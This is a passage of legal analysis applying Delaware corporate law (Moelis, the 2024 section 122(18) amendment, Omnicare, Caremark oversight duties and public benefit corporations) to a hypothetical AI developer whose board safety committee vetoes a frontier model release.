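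*Wagner* concerned far fewer rights than *Moelis*. Ruby Wagner challenged only three consent rights, which BRP had given its earlier owners when it went public in October 2019, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's order in the later appeal, *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026). After she sued, BRP and the main holder of those rights agreed that the company could act without consent if its independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the best interest of the company and its stockholders. The Court of Chancery held that this exception did not make her claims moot.

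An exception like BRP's would not help the four directors in the example who want to release the model. If all seven directors are independent, the safety committee's three members can prevent unanimity and so keep the trust's veto in force.

In *Seavitt*, a software company called N-able had a charter that made the board's powers subject to a stockholder agreement with its private equity investors. The company argued that this reference satisfied section 141(a). The court disagreed, holding that a charter could not incorporate the terms of a private agreement merely by referring to it. A drafter relying on the charter should therefore write out the whole release veto there, because a line that makes the board's powers "subject to the agreement with the Safety Trust" would be open to the same objection.

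### Void and voidable

The pension fund had sued almost nine years after Moelis signed the agreement. Whether the suit came too late depended on if the terms were void or voidable. A void act has no legal effect, and neither later approval nor the passage of time can cure it. A voidable act stands unless someone successfully challenges it. The company can ratify it or rely on defences such as laches, which defeats a claim brought after unreasonable delay.

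In a separate opinion on 12 February 2024, eleven days before his ruling on the merits, Laster rejected the company's laches defence. He reasoned that terms violating section 141(a) were void, so a delay in suing could not make them valid. He also held that the wrong continued for as long as the agreement was in force.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed on 20 January 2026. According to Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the justices asked whether the pension fund had shown that there was no lawful way to reach the same arrangement, rather than whether the company had used a valid method. The company argued that it could have put the terms in its charter, as Laster had said Moelis should have done, and the fund could not identify any mandatory rule against that. The terms were therefore at most voidable, laches was available as a defence,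 and the agreement survived.

The court then held that the fund had sued too late. Signing the agreement was a single act with lasting effects, so the period for suing began in 2014. By analogy with the statute of limitations, the fund had three years, and Justice Traynor noted that nothing had hidden the claim or prevented a timely suit. The court presumed that the long delay had prejudiced the company, even though the parties agreed on the facts, and found nothing to rebut that presumption.

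The court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a). Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, note that it also did not address the company's arguments about standing and ripeness. The court did not apply section 122(18), the 2024 provision authorising agreements of this kind, because the legislature had exempted pending lawsuits. Laster's distinction between governance and commercial contracts is therefore a trial judge's analysis that the Supreme Court has neither approved nor rejected. The *Abercrombie* test has stronger authority because the Supreme Court itself has used it.

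In *Dollens*, Laster called the new approach "hypothetical legal significance" because it depends on what a company could have done. He welcomed it, since a void act can also invalidate later acts that rely on it.

A charter can probably contain a release veto, so under this test a veto in a stockholder agreement should be at most voidable, and it would become harder to challenge as it aged. In *BRP*, Wagner sued a little more than three years after the public offering, and after *Moelis* she conceded that laches barred her facial claims. In May 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling she had won. If the example company had signed its agreement with the trust four years ago, a facial challenge brought now would probably be too late.

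Even an old veto might still be open to challenge, though. Wagner tried to continue with an as-applied challenge, but the court noted that she had not alleged that anyone had ever exercised a consent right. A trust's first refusal would be such an exercise, and opponents could argue that it gave them a new claim, however old the agreement was. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument. Laches could also count against a veto holder who knew of a planned launch and waited too long to sue.

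The company in *Moelis* defended its own agreement. In a release dispute, the trust might instead sue to enforce the veto, and the company might argue that the veto was unlawful. Boards have made similar arguments, as the trustees did in *Chapin*. *Moelis* does not settle whether a company can still raise that defence after a stockholder's time to sue has run out.

### An agreement with one veto

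Suppose the example company's agreement with the trust contains a single restriction:

> The Company shall not release a frontier model without the prior written consent of the Safety Trust.

No court has applied *Abercrombie* to a clause giving a board committee a veto over the release of frontier models (the most capable models of their time), so what follows is analysis. Section 122(18) now gives many stockholder agreements the statutory basis that the Moelis agreement lacked, but the *Abercrombie* test still matters for a veto that falls outside that section.

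The clause looks like a governance arrangement because the trust is a stockholder with no real financial stake, gives nothing in return for the veto, and would want an injunction if the company broke its promise. If the company cannot end the agreement, its duration also suggests governance.

A cloud provider could argue more convincingly that its restriction was part of a commercial contract. It might lend the company $2 billion of computing and forbid it to offer a new model on the provider's servers until the model passes a safety test. That restriction would protect the provider's own business, particularly if it ended when the company repaid the loan. *Sample* gives this argument some support. The company there had promised the buyer of a 29% stake that it would not issue more shares for five years without the buyer's consent, and the court dismissed the section 141(a) claim. In *Moelis*,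 Laster distinguished that promise because it was part of a commercial deal and could protect the buyer's investment.

If the trust's veto counts as a governance arrangement, its defenders can argue that it covers only one subject, while the Moelis agreement covered eighteen. The directors would still set the budget, choose the chief executive, raise money and decide what to build. The DGCL also has no section on product releases, so the veto would avoid the other problems that the court found in *Wagner* and *Seavitt*. And because officers usually decide on releases, a promise by the company not to release a model might not interfere with any decision that the law requires the board to make.

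The last argument is weaker in the example because the full board has taken up the release and four directors want to approve it. The trust's refusal would stop them from carrying out their decision.

Opponents can also cite Laster's conclusion that "a constraint in a single area can be enough". The restriction in *Quickturn* lasted only six months, and the agreement in *Chapin* covered only board size and vacancies. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have let stockholders replace the chief executive. Courts may regard the subjects of these cases (takeovers, board seats and top management) as more fundamental than product decisions, but a release can matter just as much to an AI developer. If the example company earns 80% of its revenue from its newest model, a trust that can refuse the next one has great influence over the company's income,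 fundraising and the value of its research. The trust could also use its consent as leverage, for example by agreeing to a launch only if the board replaced the chief executive.

The same clause might therefore restrict one company much more than another. A large retailer that sells an AI model as a sideline could give a trust this veto and still control most of its business. If a company sells little besides AI models, an indefinite power to refuse any frontier model for any reason would be at serious risk of being found invalid under Laster's reasoning, though he left open whether smaller sets of rights would be valid.

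A drafter could reduce the risk by limiting the veto to models above a stated level of capability, allowing a refusal only after a failed test, and ending the agreement after a few years. The drafter could also add an exception for the board's fiduciary duties, like the one in *Dollens*. In that case, the founders and other early owners of Goosehead, an insurance company, had consent rights over matters such as mergers, share issues and new lines of business. Under a settlement that Laster approved in June 2026, they kept many of those rights, but the board can act without their consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it. The board must normally give them notice and a hearing first.

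With that exception, the four directors could hear the trustees' objections, vote 4–3 that their duties required the release, and go ahead. If the trust then sued, the directors would have to show that their conclusion was reasonable. Laster noted that Goosehead's exception gives a board less freedom than the business judgment rule would, so an honest preference for releasing the model might not be enough.

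## What the 2024 amendment lets a stockholder agreement do

The Delaware legislature changed the law before the *Moelis* appeal was decided. Lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 313 on 23 May 2024, three months after Laster's ruling, and the governor signed it on 17 July. The bill added section 122(18) to the DGCL, which lets a corporation promise a stockholder that it will not take a given action without someone's consent. The example company's board could use this section to make every release depend on the safety committee's approval, without amending the charter. If the four directors released the model anyway, the company would have broken a contract, but the release would probably still be a valid corporate act.

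Stockholder agreements were traditionally contracts among stockholders about how they would use their own rights. In *Potential Fiduciary Implications Presented by Shareholder Agreements Post-DGCL Section 122(18)*, Hiatt (2025) calls contracts between a corporation and a stockholder "new wave" agreements and notes that they often keep a favoured stockholder in control after its voting power has shrunk. Ken Moelis had such an agreement, and the Safety Trust would have one too.

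### What the section requires

The enacted text is in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*. Section 122 lists powers that every Delaware corporation has even if its charter does not mention them, such as the power to sue, own property and appoint officers.

Paragraph (18) opens with "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", which removes the objection that defeated Moelis's consent rights in the Court of Chancery. In *Masimo Corporation v. Kiani* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook read those words to mean that paragraph (18) overrides section 141(a) wherever the two conflict. A challenger could therefore no longer defeat a qualifying agreement by showing, under *Abercrombie*, that it substantially limits the directors' freedom, and would need another ground.

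The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner (someone who owns shares held in another's name, such as a broker's), and must sign in that capacity. The section sets no minimum stake. A safety institute that owns no shares and expects none cannot use the section, but the Safety Trust can if it holds the company's one special share, even if that share carries no consent right.

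If the cloud provider that lends the example company computing signs only as a lender, the company must rely on its general power to make contracts under section 122(13), and the older case law still applies. If the provider also owns shares, the parties may argue about whether it signed as a lender or as a stockholder.

The company must also receive something in return, which the statute calls "minimum consideration" and leaves to the board to determine. Zeberkiewicz (2024), whose law firm helped draft the bill, writes in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that the board does not have to set a figure and need only approve an agreement under which the company clearly receives some consideration. The stockholder's promise to do something, or not to do it, can count.

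This requirement separates bargains from arrangements that a company adopts without getting anything in return. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) cites *Quickturn* and *CA v. AFSCME* as cases whose outcomes the amendment would not change. An irrevocable board resolution that protects the safety committee is therefore as weak as it was before 2024. The trust's agreement should include a real commitment by the trust, such as paying for independent evaluations of new models.

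The statute lists three kinds of promise that the corporation can make, without limiting it to these.

| What the corporation can promise | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Not to take a specified action | It will not release a model that fails a named safety test |
| Not to take a specified action without the consent of a named person or body | It will not release a model without the safety committee's approval |
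| That it, or another person or body, will act or refrain from acting | The board will keep the safety committee in existence |

### Terms that the charter overrides

A term in a stockholder agreement is unenforceable against the corporation to the extent that it conflicts with the charter or would violate Delaware law if it were in the charter. A charter can probably contain a release veto, so an agreement probably can too. A promise to give the safety directors permanent board seats would be unenforceable in either document.

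The one exception concerns section 115, which doesn't let a charter or bylaws prohibit stockholders from bringing claims about a corporation's internal affairs in the Delaware courts. But a stockholder agreement can send those claims to another state's courts or to arbitration.

Under the statute, a restriction does not conflict with the DGCL or the charter merely because one of them authorises the board to take the restricted action. Without this provision, a challenger might argue that any veto conflicts with the rule, repeated in many charters, that the board manages the company.

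The same sentence also supports contract terms on committee seats. In *Moelis*, Laster held that a contract could not dictate committee membership, partly because section 141(c)(2) gives the board the power to designate committees. Under the 2024 text, that power alone no longer invalidates such a term. Zeberkiewicz wrote that carefully drafted terms requiring the board to appoint specified directors to committees, or requiring specified directors to consent to corporate actions, "should be facially valid".

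A charter can still withhold this power from the corporation. According to the synopsis, it could do so for all of these agreements or only for particular types. An assessor who is shown a stockholder agreement should therefore ask for the charter too. The statute also does not distinguish between conflicting charter terms that predate the agreement and those adopted later.

### Old agreements and pending suits

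The amendment took effect on 1 August 2024 and applies to contracts made before or after that date. It does not apply to lawsuits completed or pending on or before that date. The Delaware Supreme Court noted this exception in *BRP* because Wagner had sued in 2023.

An AI developer that signed a stockholder agreement containing a release veto in 2022 can therefore rely on the section if someone first challenges the agreement now. The agreement must still meet the section's conditions, including consideration.

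### The committee as approver

A board committee is not a stockholder, so the company cannot make a section 122(18) agreement with it. Instead, the company promises the trust not to release a model without the committee's approval. The statute allows "one or more persons or bodies" to give consent, and its examples include the board and one or more current or future directors. A committee of three directors fits easily within those words, although no court appears to have applied them to a release veto.

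An outside panel of safety researchers could probably also be the approver, even though its members could not sit on a board committee. The main complication is section 122(5), which the same bill amended. Under it, a contract that empowers an officer or agent to act for the corporation remains subject to section 141(a). A panel that can only refuse consent does not obviously act for the corporation, but one that could order a launch might.

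The company makes its promise to the trust, so the trust can sue if the company breaks it. The committee's members have no contractual claim unless the agreement gives them one. The company and the trust could agree to drop the requirement without asking the committee. The committee's veto therefore depends on the trust's willingness to defend it, and the trustees may be reluctant to do so if they rely on the company for money or want the model released.

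### A promise by the company, not by its directors

The last sentence of section 122(18) subjects the corporation to the remedies available under the contract's governing law. According to the synopsis, the section authorises remedies only against the corporation. It does not cover a contract that binds directors as parties or penalises them for how they vote. If the agreement made each of the four directors personally liable for approving a release, that term would have to be valid under older cases such as *Abercrombie*.

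Zeberkiewicz notes that a charter provision can let a stockholder bring about a corporate action directly, while one of these agreements may give the stockholder only a claim for breach or attempted breach. If the example company's charter gave the committee sole authority over releases, the board's 4–3 vote to ship would have no effect. Under the agreement, the board keeps its power to approve the release, and the trust has to go to court. It can argue that the company is attempting a breach as soon as the four directors approve the launch, before customers have the model.

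A further limit described in the synopsis is that the company must still obtain any stockholder vote the DGCL requires, so a court could not order it to complete a merger that its stockholders had not approved. This limit matters less for a release veto because the trust would only be asking the company not to release the model, and withholding a model requires no stockholder vote.

### Fiduciary duties remain

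Section 122(18) gives the company the power to sign a stockholder agreement, but according to the synopsis, directors' fiduciary duties still apply when they decide to sign it and when they decide whether to perform or breach it. A court can set an agreement aside if, for instance, the stockholder helped the directors breach their duties.

Suppose the example company's directors expect to lose the next election, and sign an agreement that gives a trust run by their friends a veto over releases for 20 years. The agreement might meet every requirement of section 122(18). A stockholder could still argue that the directors were trying to keep control of the company after leaving office, and a court would examine their reasons for signing.

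The four directors who want to ship might also argue that performing the agreement would breach their duties. The synopsis gives them some support, because it says that even a claim for damages may face equitable limits if making or performing the contract breaches a fiduciary duty. But Delaware judges have warned that directors' fiduciary status does not give them "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts", which Cook repeated in August 2026. So the directors may not be able to escape the agreement just because they sincerely believe the company would be better off without it.

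### The dispute over the bill

Law professors and Laster opposed the bill. They objected mainly that it let directors give away the board's powers without asking the stockholders. Laster had ruled that consent rights as broad as Moelis's had to be in the charter. The bill let a founder who had chosen most of the directors get the same rights from them by contract, then keep those rights after selling most of his shares. Critics also argued that the legislature should have waited for the Delaware Supreme Court to hear the *Moelis* appeal.

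The bill's drafters, who came from the Delaware bar, thought companies needed certainty. The synopsis quotes Laster's remark in *Moelis* that the wide use of stockholder agreements "suggests that greater statutory guidance may be beneficial". Zeberkiewicz explained that the drafters wanted to remove "the taint of facial invalidity" from these agreements. They preferred to have courts deal with abuses case by case, through fiduciary duties, much as Strine had argued in *Sample*.

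Zeberkiewicz also answered the concern that a board could sign away almost anything. He accepted that the section's plain language appears to let a board bind the company to approve a merger at a stockholder's direction. But he expected the section to have a much narrower effect in practice, because it doesn't expressly allow an agreement to bind individual directors and no agreement can replace a required stockholder vote.

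That answer is less reassuring for product releases, which need no stockholder vote. The section would let a board promise a trust that no model will ship without a safety committee's approval, but it would also let a board promise an investor that every model will ship within 60 days of the end of training. If the committee then refused a release, the company would breach its agreement with the investor. A court might eventually set such a promise aside on fiduciary grounds, but only if someone sued.

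The critics were right that the appeal might make part of the bill unnecessary. Even without the bill, the 2026 ruling would have protected many old agreements from facial challenges because stockholders had waited too long to sue. The bill matters more for new agreements, which a stockholder could otherwise have challenged in time.

### What courts have decided so far

In 2026, Cook applied or considered section 122(18) in at least three cases. All three concerned where a dispute should be heard, so none decided whether a particular consent right was valid. But they show how courts may decide who counts as a stockholder under the section, which lawsuits it covers, and whom an agreement binds.

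*Masimo* concerned the severance terms that the hedge fund Politan had challenged in a 2022 lawsuit. Joe Kiani founded Masimo and ran it until September 2024. His employment agreement promised him 2.7 million share units and $35 million if he resigned under certain conditions, such as after losing the chairmanship. After stockholders voted him off the board, he resigned and sued for the money in California, where the agreement required the parties to litigate. Masimo then sued in Delaware to invalidate the agreement, alleging that it resulted from breaches of fiduciary duty.

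Before 2024, the company would have had a strong argument for keeping the case in Delaware. Delaware courts had held that a forum clause in an ordinary contract does not cover claims for breach of fiduciary duty, because fiduciary duties come from corporate law and would exist without the contract. Cook held that section 122(18) had ended this rule for stockholder agreements.

The company replied that Kiani had signed as an employee, not as a stockholder. Cook decided that Kiani had signed as both. The agreement gave Kiani great influence over who sat on the board, which related to his position as the company's controlling stockholder. He was also a prospective stockholder, because the promised share units equalled about 5% of the company's outstanding shares. Cook therefore dismissed the Delaware case on 21 April 2026.

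Cook used Laster's seven signs of a governance agreement to decide whether the 2024 amendment covered the agreement. In *Moelis*, those signs subjected a contract to review under section 141(a), but they now help show that the amendment protects a contract from that section. The trust's agreement has most of them. The trust must still provide some consideration, though, so a drafter cannot omit it to make the agreement look like pure governance.

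Cook did not define the full range of contracts the section covers. He also limited his ruling to the forum clause and left open how sections 122(5) and 122(18) would affect Kiani's other terms. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Applies Moelis Amendment to Enforce Forum Selection in Stockholder Employment Agreement* (2026) suggested that the section could reach agreements with any employee who receives equity. On that reading, an AI developer might be able to make its promise to a group of employees who own shares, instead of to a trust.

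The exception for pending suits determined the outcome of *Mayya v. Lee*, which Cook (2026) decided on 27 July. In 2020, the electronics company LG bought control of Alphonso, an advertising technology start-up, through a subsidiary. A stockholder agreement let certain minority stockholders choose three of Alphonso's seven directors. At least one of those three had to approve certain decisions, including any deal between Alphonso and the subsidiary or its affiliates.

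In December 2022, the subsidiary used its votes to remove the minority's directors. Some of the minority stockholders sued in March 2023, and after a trial the court held the removal invalid. The case continued with fiduciary claims, which the defendants wanted to arbitrate. Cook refused because the suit had begun before section 122(18) took effect, even though a new plaintiff had taken over in March 2026. Under the older law, Alphonso could not agree in advance by contract to arbitrate those claims.

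Cook did not rule on the approval rights themselves, but they closely resemble a safety committee's veto under the second kind of promise in section 122(18). The dispute also shows how a majority might attack such a veto. If LG's subsidiary could remove the minority's directors, it did not need to persuade them to approve anything.

In *The Special Committee of Iridium Industries, Inc. v. Sassouni*, Cook (2026) considered whether a committee could avoid an agreement that it had not signed. Iridium and its founders, brothers Jack and Eli Sassouni, had signed a stockholder agreement that sent disputes about the company to arbitration in New York. In 2025, two of Iridium's three directors formed a special committee and sued Jack, the third director, alleging that he had withheld financial records from a newly appointed finance chief.

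The committee argued that it had never signed the agreement and that its members were acting as directors, not stockholders. Cook rejected both arguments. The complaint named the company as the plaintiff, and the company had signed the agreement. He reasoned that a committee using the company's powers remains subject to the company's contracts. On 5 August 2026 he paused the case so that the arbitrators could decide whether the dispute should be arbitrated.

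This reasoning would help the trust against the four directors in the example. They could not disregard the company's promise on the grounds that they never signed it or that they acted through a new committee. But the safety committee would be bound too. If it had authority to sue in the company's name to stop the release, and the agreement had a similarly broad arbitration clause, the four directors could ask the court to send the dispute to arbitration.

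Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* (2026) recommends broad arbitration clauses to companies with few stockholders, partly because arbitration can be faster, cheaper and more private than litigation. A trust that exists to keep dangerous models off the market may want a dispute over a release to be public, even if privacy may suit a family business.

### A clause for the example company

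The example company could use the following terms, with "release" defined as in the charter clause above. These terms assume that the trust already holds the special share and that the share carries no consent right.

> In exchange for the Safety Trust's promise to pay for an independent safety evaluation of each new model, the Corporation agrees with the Trust, in the Trust's capacity as a stockholder: (1) The Corporation shall not make a release without the Safety Committee's prior written approval. (2) The board shall maintain a Safety Committee of three directors and shall not add or remove a member without the Trust's written consent. (3) The Corporation shall notify the Trust of each planned release at least 30 days in advance, and of the Committee's decision within one day. (4) Only the Corporation is liable for a breach. The Trust may seek, in the Court of Chancery, any remedy available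 under Delaware law.

Each part relies on different words in section 122(18).

| Part of the clause | Basis in the statute |
|---|---|
| The trust's promise to pay for evaluations | "Minimum consideration", which the board determines |
| "In the Trust's capacity as a stockholder" | The requirement that the stockholder sign "in its or their capacity as such" |
| Paragraph 1, the committee's approval | Item (b), on the consent of "persons or bodies", which may include directors |
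| Paragraph 2, the committee's members | Item (c), on promises that a body such as the board will act or refrain from acting |
| Paragraph 3, notice to the trust | Item (c), on promises that the corporation itself will act |
| Paragraph 4, liability and remedies | The last sentence, on remedies against the corporation |

The choice of court in paragraph 4 does not need the special exception for section 115, because it keeps disputes in Delaware.

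If the company had signed this agreement a year before the dispute, the four directors would break paragraph 2 by replacing the committee's members, and paragraph 1 by releasing the model after the committee's 3–0 refusal. The trust would have known about the launch for at least 20 days when ten days remained, and would learn of the refusal within a day.

The agreement does not limit how stockholders vote, so the founders and employees could still use their combined 55 votes to remove the safety directors from the board. The committee would then have no members, and the board could not appoint new ones without the trust's consent. Until the trust agreed to replacements, nobody could give the approval that paragraph 1 requires, and any release would breach the agreement.

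## Directors' duties when a committee has refused a release

Four directors of the example company think the safety committee is wrong to refuse the release. Each owes the corporation her own best judgment, so they may worry that obeying the committee would breach their duties. If they can lawfully overrule the committee, they may also worry that stockholders will sue them for doing so.

### Obeying a veto in the charter

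The four directors outside the committee run little risk by obeying a veto in the charter, because the charter gives the committee both the power to decide on releases and the duties that come with it. A stockholder who wanted the model released would be objecting to the charter rather than to the four directors' conduct. The four can still send the committee new test results or propose a charter amendment to the stockholders.

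Defying the veto would be much riskier for directors than complying with it. The business judgment rule protects only decisions that a board has the power to make, and directors who knowingly violated the charter would struggle to show that they had acted in good faith. No court has applied these principles to a release veto.

### Obeying a promise that the board made

The answer is less clear if the board promised the Safety Trust in a stockholder agreement not to release a model without the committee's approval. Many contracts deal with this problem through a "fiduciary out", a term that frees the company from a promise when the directors' duties require it. The exception in the Goosehead settlement was a fiduciary out, but the example company's agreement has none.

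The best authority for requiring a fiduciary out is *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2003). In July 2002 NCS, a health-care company close to insolvency, agreed to merge with Genesis, which had given the board less than 24 hours to accept. The contract had no effective fiduciary out and required NCS to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if its directors changed their minds. Two directors who held a majority of the votes also bound themselves to vote in favour. Genesis was offering shares worth about $1.60 for each NCS share, and Omnicare later made a firm offer of $3.50 in cash. The NCS board then urged stockholders to reject the Genesis merger, but the two directors' promised votes were enough to approve it.

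In Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare, the Delaware Supreme Court stopped a merger by three votes to two. The majority held that directors' duties are "unremitting", and that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it prevents directors from carrying them out. The NCS board was therefore required to negotiate a fiduciary out, a clause that would have let it leave the deal if its duties required.

The four directors could argue that their company's promise has the same defect. If the company were running out of money and needed the new model's revenue to survive, a promise with no exception would stop the board from responding when its judgment mattered most.

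The two dissenting justices replied that certainty has value, because Genesis would not have made its offer without it. A safety promise arguably depends on certainty even more, since a veto that lapses whenever directors change their minds is worth little to the trust. *Out with Fiduciary Out?* (Firer and Libson, 2023) describes another objection, from the legal scholar Sean Griffith, who asked why a board's duties at a later date should override its duties when it made the promise. Directors who sign a safety agreement a year before a launch may well judge the risk better than directors deciding ten days before it.

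Later judges have narrowed *Omnicare* without overruling it. They have allowed mergers without a fiduciary out where the other stockholders could still vote the deal down, or where a majority approved it in writing almost immediately after signing. Strine called the decision an "aberrational departure" from the principle that a board must act reasonably in the circumstances. Firer and Libson defend it, arguing that stockholders can't tell whether a merger price is good unless rivals remain free to bid. That argument does little to help the four, because a release veto doesn't stop rivals from bidding.

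Laster (2012), in *Omnicare's Silver Lining*, read the decision more narrowly. He argued that the NCS directors breached their duties when they signed, because they already knew of an offer worth nearly twice as much and expected Omnicare to bid again. On this reading, a contract that was proper when signed does not become improper because circumstances later change. He relied on *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had no free-standing right to abandon a merger agreement. They could rescind it, but the buyer might then sue the company for breach.

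Laster's reading fits better with section 122(18), which would achieve little if directors could escape an agreement whenever they disagreed with it. If informed directors without conflicts signed the trust's agreement, the four can probably obey it safely. If a court adopted the broad reading of *Omnicare*, the trust could not enforce the promise, but directors who had kept it would still have a good defence, because weighing lost sales against a lawsuit and a damaged reputation is an ordinary business judgment.

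Directors should still use whatever discretion the agreement leaves them. Laster notes that a board's duties may require it to waive a contractual protection. By analogy, directors who believed that a refusal was seriously harming the company might have to ask the trust for an exemption.

### Overruling the committee lawfully

If the committee's power comes only from a board resolution, the four directors can withdraw it, and after *Quickturn* they could probably do so even if the resolution called the power "irrevocable". They could also leave the refusal in place. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on a board committee's report, which helps a director who is unsure about the model and defers to colleagues who have studied it. If the four overrule the committee, they lose the protection of relying on its report and need another basis for their decision.

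Delaware courts distinguish what directors should do from how closely a judge will examine what they did. Cook (2026) describes three levels of review in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The business judgment rule is the most lenient. Under enhanced scrutiny, which applies in cases such as a sale of control, the court asks whether directors acted reasonably. Entire fairness, the strictest, usually applies when the decision-makers have a serious conflict of interest. A court would normally review a product release under the business judgment rule, even if the committee had strong evidence against the release.

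Conflicts could change that. If one of the four directors who voted for the release would receive a $5 million bonus at launch, the other six would still be free of conflict, but a challenger would point out that the motion would have failed 3–3 without the conflicted vote. The director could reduce the problem by abstaining, but the motion would then fail.

Bad faith also removes the rule's protection. It includes intentionally failing to perform a known duty, which is worse than carelessness. Without direct evidence of an improper motive, a challenger must usually show that the decision had no rational basis. The four would have a rational basis if they thought that the committee had overstated the risk, or that the company would lose its largest customers if it delayed.

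### Liability for failing to watch

Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee the company. The doctrine comes from *Caremark* (1996), in which Chancellor Allen called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a plaintiff can establish such a claim by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports.

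In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to survive a motion to dismiss. The case concerned Blue Bell, the ice-cream maker whose directors had unequal votes, after its contaminated products had killed three customers. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed to government inspections, employee manuals and outside audits. The court answered that these showed what managers were doing, not that the board had tried to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" to the company. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors could not rely on an internal safety team whose findings never reached them.

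The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied *Marchand* to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The first crash was in October 2018, and the board's first call about it was optional for directors. In February 2019 the board formally decided to delay its own investigation. It set up its first committee on aircraft safety in April, after the second crash and the grounding of the fleet. The court allowed claims against the directors to proceed both for lacking a safety reporting system and for failing to act on the first crash as a warning.

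A company with a working safety committee is in a much better position on the first ground than Blue Bell or Boeing was. But four directors who dissolve the committee and put nothing in its place may lose that advantage. They would be safer if they withdrew the committee's veto but kept its access to evaluations and its duty to report.

The second ground fits an override better, because the committee's refusal is a warning that the directors certainly received. However, such *Caremark* claims normally require evidence of corporate misconduct, and a risky model may be lawful. The Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against Citigroup's directors, even though the bank had lost billions on subprime mortgages. Directors who read a warning, investigate it and disagree have not ignored it. The claim would be stronger if the committee had warned that a release would break a safety law, or if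 the four saw reports of serious harm after the launch and did nothing.

### The record an override creates

An override creates evidence that most release decisions lack. The committee's written refusal shows what risk it identified and when the other directors learned of it. The board minutes record the 4–3 vote, and the three committee members can ask that the minutes include their objections.

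Stockholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can demand certain corporate records under section 220 of the DGCL. The plaintiffs in *Marchand* and *Boeing* used this right before they sued. A 2025 amendment focused section 220 on formal records, including minutes and materials given to the board, so stockholders may find it harder to get directors' e-mails than they did in *Boeing*. The committee's refusal would probably count as board material if the directors received it for the meeting.

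Gaps in these records can hurt directors too. Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the court as saying it could reasonably infer that helpful information missing from the documents "does not exist". If the four discussed the committee's findings for three hours but the minutes mention only the vote, a judge may assume early in the case that the discussion never happened.

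Careful directors can also create evidence against their colleagues. On 15 March 2019, two days after the US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX, one Boeing director proposed by e-mail that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. The court treated the e-mail as evidence that directors knew what they should have been doing. It drew the same conclusion from another director's false statements to newspapers about how quickly the board had responded. A company that overruled its safety committee while telling customers that the committee approved every model would create similar evidence.

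### What changes in a public benefit corporation

In an ordinary corporation, directors can consider users and the public only as a means of benefiting stockholders, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains. A director who obeys the committee can usually meet this standard by pointing to the lawsuits and lost trust that a dangerous model could cause. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), the balancing duty in section 365(a) also lets her weigh the harm to users and the public for its own sake.

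The same section makes an override easier to defend. *Drakes Landing*, the first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties, concerned MPower, a lender to international students that urgently needed cash. Two funds offered a rescue that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Cook held that PBC directors need not pursue the best price above all else, even in a sale of control, and dismissed the suit under section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested balancing decisions. The plaintiffs had conceded that they could not allege gross negligence, according to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*.

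A release decision that trades safety against revenue would probably qualify for the same protection, whether the board chooses to release or to wait. PBC status therefore does not require the four to accept the committee's view of that trade-off. OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule and may consider only the mission on safety matters.

Under the Delaware Code, PBC directors do not owe outsiders a duty merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by the model might sue the company under other laws, but could not use section 365 to sue the four directors for striking the wrong balance. Owning shares that would rise in value after a launch does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking that balance, unless it would in an ordinary corporation.

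PBCs must report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their stated benefit, including the standards they used and whether they met them. If one of the example company's standards were "no release without committee approval", the company would have to address the override in its report.

### The same override, handled in two ways

In both cases below, the example company is an ordinary corporation, the committee's power comes from a resolution, and the board votes 4–3 to withdraw the committee's veto and approve the release. None of the four directors in the majority has a conflict of interest.

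In the first case, the four commission a second technical review on the day of the refusal. An outside laboratory receives the committee's findings and full access to the model. After six days, it reports that the risk is real but that two added safeguards should control it. The board meets on the eighth day, hears the committee's reply and approves the release with those safeguards.

In the second case, a competitor launches a similar model on the afternoon of the refusal. The bylaws allow a meeting on a few hours' notice, and the four vote that evening to release the model the next morning.

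| Evidence in the records | Second review | Same-day vote |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's refusal | The board discussed each finding | The directors received it an hour before the meeting |
| Other technical advice | The laboratory's report | None |
| Reasons in the minutes | Why the safeguards answer the refusal | The competitor's launch and expected lost sales |
| Plan after release | Weekly incident reports to the board | None |

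A stockholder would have great difficulty challenging the first decision. The four directors were informed, and section 141(e) would protect their reliance on the laboratory's report. That protection would be much weaker if they had picked a laboratory with no relevant experience or promised it a bonus for a favourable report. If the second review had agreed with the committee, commissioning it would have left the directors worse off, because they would have had two warnings on file.

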